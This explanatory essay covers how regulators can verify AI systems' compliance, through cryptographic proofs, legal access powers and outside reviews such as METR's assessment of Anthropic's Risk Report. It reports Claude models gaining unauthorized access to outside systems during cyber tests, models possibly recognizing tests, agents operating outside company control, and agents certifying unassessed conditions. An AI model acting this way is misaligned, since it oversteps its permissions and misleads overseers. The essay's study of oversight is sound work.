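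*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that an automatic compliance check needs information that is complete, up to date and verifiable. It describes verifying this information remotely, without direct access to it, as an open problem. Cryptography helps most with verifiability. For example, a proof that a log hasn't changed since yesterday doesn't show that the log was complete yesterday.

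### From one answer to every input

Proving that a system gave an answer is different from proving that the system obeys a rule. Suppose the lender attaches a valid proof to all ten million of its decisions in a year. These proofs can be enough to check the rate rule, because that rule concerns those applicants. For the never rule, the regulator can establish that none of the ten million answers disclosed a bank statement, but an application next year may trigger a disclosure. The proofs can't settle the eventual rule either, because an applicant who is still waiting has no decision to prove.

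The comparison rule requires a decision on an application that nobody submitted. When someone applies, the lender can also run the committed model on a copy of the application with the protected attribute swapped, and prove in zero knowledge that both decisions are the same. This would roughly double the computation and cover every real applicant, though not everyone who might apply. Broader claims take more computation. Franzese and colleagues report that FairProof, an earlier system that proves that a neural network treats similar people alike, took about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 weights.

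Interactive proofs can in principle cover every input. Let *v*(*x*) be 1 if the committed system breaks the rule on application *x*, and 0 otherwise. On the form with forty yes/no boxes, the system obeys the rule exactly when

> the sum of *v*(*x*) over all 2⁴⁰ applications is 0.

Sumcheck can prove this total in forty rounds, with further rounds to check the values of *v*. The regulator has little work to do, but the lender generally has to calculate *v* for all trillion applications. At a thousand applications per second, including the work for the proof, this would take about 35 years on one machine. The method is impractical for prompts of 1,000 tokens because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

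The lender can avoid this search if it has a certificate of compliance for all inputs, such as a formal proof about its code. It could then prove in zero knowledge that a public checker accepts the certificate for the committed program, without revealing either the certificate or the program. The lender would still have to find such a certificate first.

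## What access do current laws give regulators, and whose word does it rest on?

The laws described here don't ask companies for cryptographic proof of which system gave an answer. Instead, they let regulators demand documents, question a system, enter offices or fine companies that mislead them. How much a regulator still depends on the company's word varies widely, as the position in December 2026 shows:

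| Law | Who chooses the evidence | Who runs the tests | Can the regulator observe the deployed system? | Penalty for false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Yes, including the servers | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as the lender's | The company at first, then the authority | The company at first, then the authority | Yes, even under a cover identity | Up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
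| EU Digital Services Act | The platform and its auditor, or the Commission | An auditor the platform pays, or the Commission | Yes, by order | Up to 1% of turnover |
| New York City's hiring law | The employer or software vendor, and the auditor | An auditor they hire | The law gives no special access | Up to $1,500 per violation of the law |
| California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models | The developer | The developer, plus an independent auditor in Illinois from 2028 | The reporting duties don't provide for it | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |
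| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | The federal government | Only before release | No published penalty, but general law on false statements applies |

### General-purpose models in the EU

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the GPT and Claude series, which can perform many different tasks. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a model if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission may demand access to the model through an API or by other means, including source code.

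These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Detailed rules followed eight days later in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

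Access to the hosting computers matters most for detecting unfaithful interfaces, because an inspector could see which weights load when a member of the public sends a prompt. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This serves the same purpose as the oblivious audit, which hides the auditor's questions from the company. But the provider's engineers switch off the logs, so the Commission must trust that they did so or check the servers itself. The request for access must state its purpose and reasons, so the provider knows that an evaluation is coming.

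*Article 101* in the European Commission's text sets fines for misleading information and for failing to give access to the model. It doesn't mention providers that connect the Commission's account to a different model. Doing so arguably counts as failing to give access, but a court might have to decide. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continued over time, the five years start when it ends.

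So far the European Commission is holding these powers in reserve. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogues with providers its first tool and says it may use the formal powers if dialogue isn't sufficient. A dialogue depends heavily on what the provider chooses to explain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't tell whether providers meet their obligations without reliable information.

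### The lender under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies credit assessment as high-risk, but the lender's main duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review.

The authority that supervises the lender's financial business will normally check its AI system too. *Article 74* in the European Commission's text entitles this authority to the system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after checks based on the company's data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, and without them a neural network's source code reveals little about its decisions.

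The authority may not need the code to find out whether its test account behaves as customers' accounts do. EU product law lets market inspectors acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 extends this law to AI systems and lets inspectors use these powers remotely. Together, these provisions appear to let the authority open an account under an invented name and question the system as a customer would. To test a loan system, it would still need a believable applicant with an income and credit history that the lender can verify.

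The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order a company to give access to its system, explain it and keep the relevant data.

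The AI Office can start with a simple request for information. The company may decline, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the Office issues a formal decision, the company must answer, and it can also be penalized for leaving things out. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it submits to an inspection or gives complete answers.

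### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest platforms and search engines, whose recommendation systems select what hundreds of millions of people see. The European Commission can demand data and explanations of algorithms from these companies, inspect their premises and require access to their databases. Approved researchers can also apply for data that isn't public. The regulator or researcher decides what to ask for, but the platform usually extracts the data.

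The Act also requires a yearly independent audit. Cen and Alur call auditors external if the company hires them, under a contract that may set the scope of their work, and third-party if it doesn't. The DSA's auditors are external. The law limits the resulting conflict of interest, for example by barring an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten years in a row, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

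In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data, including through terms of service that forbade them to collect it independently. If outsiders can collect public data themselves, they can compare it with what the platform supplies.

### City, state and federal rules in the United States

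New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before an employer first uses automated hiring software, and another each year. An independent auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, usually from records of past use, and the employer publishes a summary. The result is wrong if the employer leaves rejected applicants out of the records. The law also sets no maximum difference, so a large gap does not by itself violate the law.

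Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that a city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors mostly checked whether companies had published what the law requires, which is far easier than checking whether the published numbers are correct.

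California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents (usually within 15 days), and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. The developers choose and run the tests themselves. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

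New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can check a developer's account against its internal records, which isn't possible with a published framework alone.

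At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, describes the result as licensing in practice.

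The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell what companies must show or who chooses the tests. A company that knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can still be committing a crime, even if it was free to say nothing. But the government can't establish from access before release what the company runs afterwards. For that, it would need a way to compare the tested model with the released one.

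### An outside review of Anthropic's own evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 shows what an outside reviewer can judge from material that a company supplies. The report argues that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The argument depends on a chain of claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed. The report also lists reasons these claims might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

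In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it made no redactions. METR made some minor changes during Anthropic's check but did not change its conclusions.

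Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

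So the reviewers could reject part of the company's reasoning even though all their evidence came from the company. But they couldn't tell whether that evidence was complete, because a report that left out serious incidents might have looked the same.

A company can leave out evidence without knowing it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If it had sent METR only a summary of the first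 search, neither would have known about the fourth incident.

METR has since had much deeper access. From August to October, its staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For this work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed.

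Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that might help other developers. Deeper access had made METR less dependent on Anthropic's summaries, but the public couldn't see the redacted evidence and, as METR acknowledged, had to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

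### What penalties, insiders and inspections can replace

A penalty can make a company's answers believable even if nobody can verify each one. Let *g* be what a company gains from lying, *p* the chance that someone catches it and *F* the fine. If the company cares only about its average profit, lying pays when

> *g* > *p* · *F*.

If a provider of general-purpose models has a turnover of €10 billion, the largest fine for a false answer is 3% of that, or €300 million. If the regulator has a 2% chance of discovering the lie, the expected fine is at most €6 million. At a 20% chance, that maximum rises to €60 million. This calculation leaves out lost customers and criminal charges, but it shows why a large fine has little effect unless the regulator has some independent way to detect a lie.

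An employee may be able to tell a regulator that the lender's test account runs a separate program, which no number of answers from the account could reveal. California protects certain employees of advanced AI developers who report serious dangers or violations of SB 53, and the EU's general whistleblower law covers violations of the AI Act. Former employees also speak out. Zvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued publicly that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Such a general warning can show a regulator where to look, but the regulator would need records or a specific test to prove that a system breaks a rule.

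An unannounced inspection can produce those records. Officials could go to the lender's data centre, record which program is handling applications and compare it with the one behind the test account. Since the lender wouldn't know when they were coming, it would always have to keep the two programs the same to be safe.

Software is harder to inspect than a factory. A company can replace a model in seconds, so an inspection establishes only what is running at that moment, and inspectors must rely on logs to learn what ran before. The AI Office's inspectors may enter a company's premises only within the EU, while the model might run on servers in the United States. Inspectors can ask for remote access, but then they need some assurance that they are connected to the right servers. An attestation from secure hardware could provide some of that assurance.

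A fine can make the regulator more confident that the lender is telling the truth about its tests, and may encourage more careful testing. But neither a fine nor any of these other powers can establish what the program does on inputs nobody has tried. Only a proof about the program, or some restriction on how the lender builds it, could do that.

### Which legal duties can a program check?

The law also contains many duties that a regulator can't reduce to a test. A regulator can check "keep logs for 24 months" by comparing dates, but has to use judgement to check "make an adequate disclosure". Many rules combine the two. For example, a firm may have to disclose any *material* conflict of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but somebody has to decide which conflicts are material.

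AI agents that work under such rules need to know which conditions to send to a program and which to a judge. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can tell the two apart. Rhodes, who works for the company Confidential Core AI, calls the conditions a program can check "decidable", but only by analogy with the mathematical term. The requirement that a disclosure be "adequate" isn't in that group because "adequate" has no exact definition, not because it is undecidable in Turing's sense.

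The study broke rules into 832 separate conditions and asked four models to classify each one. On clear cases, agreement between the models scored 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of those conditions as mechanical, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act.

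No model was reliably cautious. All four mistook judgements for mechanical checks more often on the rules of a working credit agent than on the legal texts. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake on the legal texts, but it did so for 71% of the credit agent's conditions that needed judgement. Rhodes suggests this is because such rules look mechanical, with conditions that name data fields such as "customer consent logged". The mistake is dangerous because the agent then certifies that it has met a condition nobody has really assessed.

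GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old by the standards of late 2026, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added made the same mistake on 92% of the credit agent's judgement conditions. The exact error rates are uncertain because a language model also supplied the reference labels for the real rules. The disagreement among models is firmer evidence, because it persisted on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted independently.

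Rhodes's remedy is to have several models first agree that a condition is mechanical, then base the final decision on a test of the program that checks it. The program must use only data that the agent can't alter, respond when the relevant facts change, and give the same result when someone rewords the record. A regulator likewise needs data that the company being checked can't alter. Even if a program correctly calculates whether the lender replied within thirty days, the result depends on the lender's word if the lender wrote the timestamps.

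### How deep should access go?

The case for deeper access is that regulators can't otherwise investigate problems that the company has missed or hidden. Access to weights also lets auditors search for rare failures that ordinary questions would probably miss. METR's November review offers some support, since its reviewers had extensive internal data when they judged that Anthropic might have crossed its warning threshold. METR's earlier review in May (METR, 2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. But neither review shows how much METR would have found with less access.

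Voluntary access also lets a company refuse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside the companies' control. These four companies chose to take part, but a company with more to hide could decline the next invitation unless access were compulsory.

Companies object that their methods are trade secrets, and access can also expose personal data. Cen and Alur note that EU regulators may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and that California's privacy law doesn't require companies to divulge trade secrets in their risk assessments. Access also raises security concerns, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. The EU's rules require outside experts to protect confidential information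 and follow security protocols, but each additional person with access still adds some risk.

Deeper audits also cost more, partly because a close study of the code may have to start again whenever the company changes its software. Expertise is scarce too. When Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as its employees, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He compared them with the large teams of examiners who work inside big banks, and expected the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard.

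These objections apply much more strongly to some kinds of access than to others. To check the lender's approval rates, the regulator mainly needs a complete list of applicants and evidence that the recorded decisions came from the deployed system, and it can get both without a copy of the weights. To rule out a disclosure that occurs on only one application in a trillion, it needs the program or a proof about it, which makes the costs of protecting the lender's secrets much harder to avoid.
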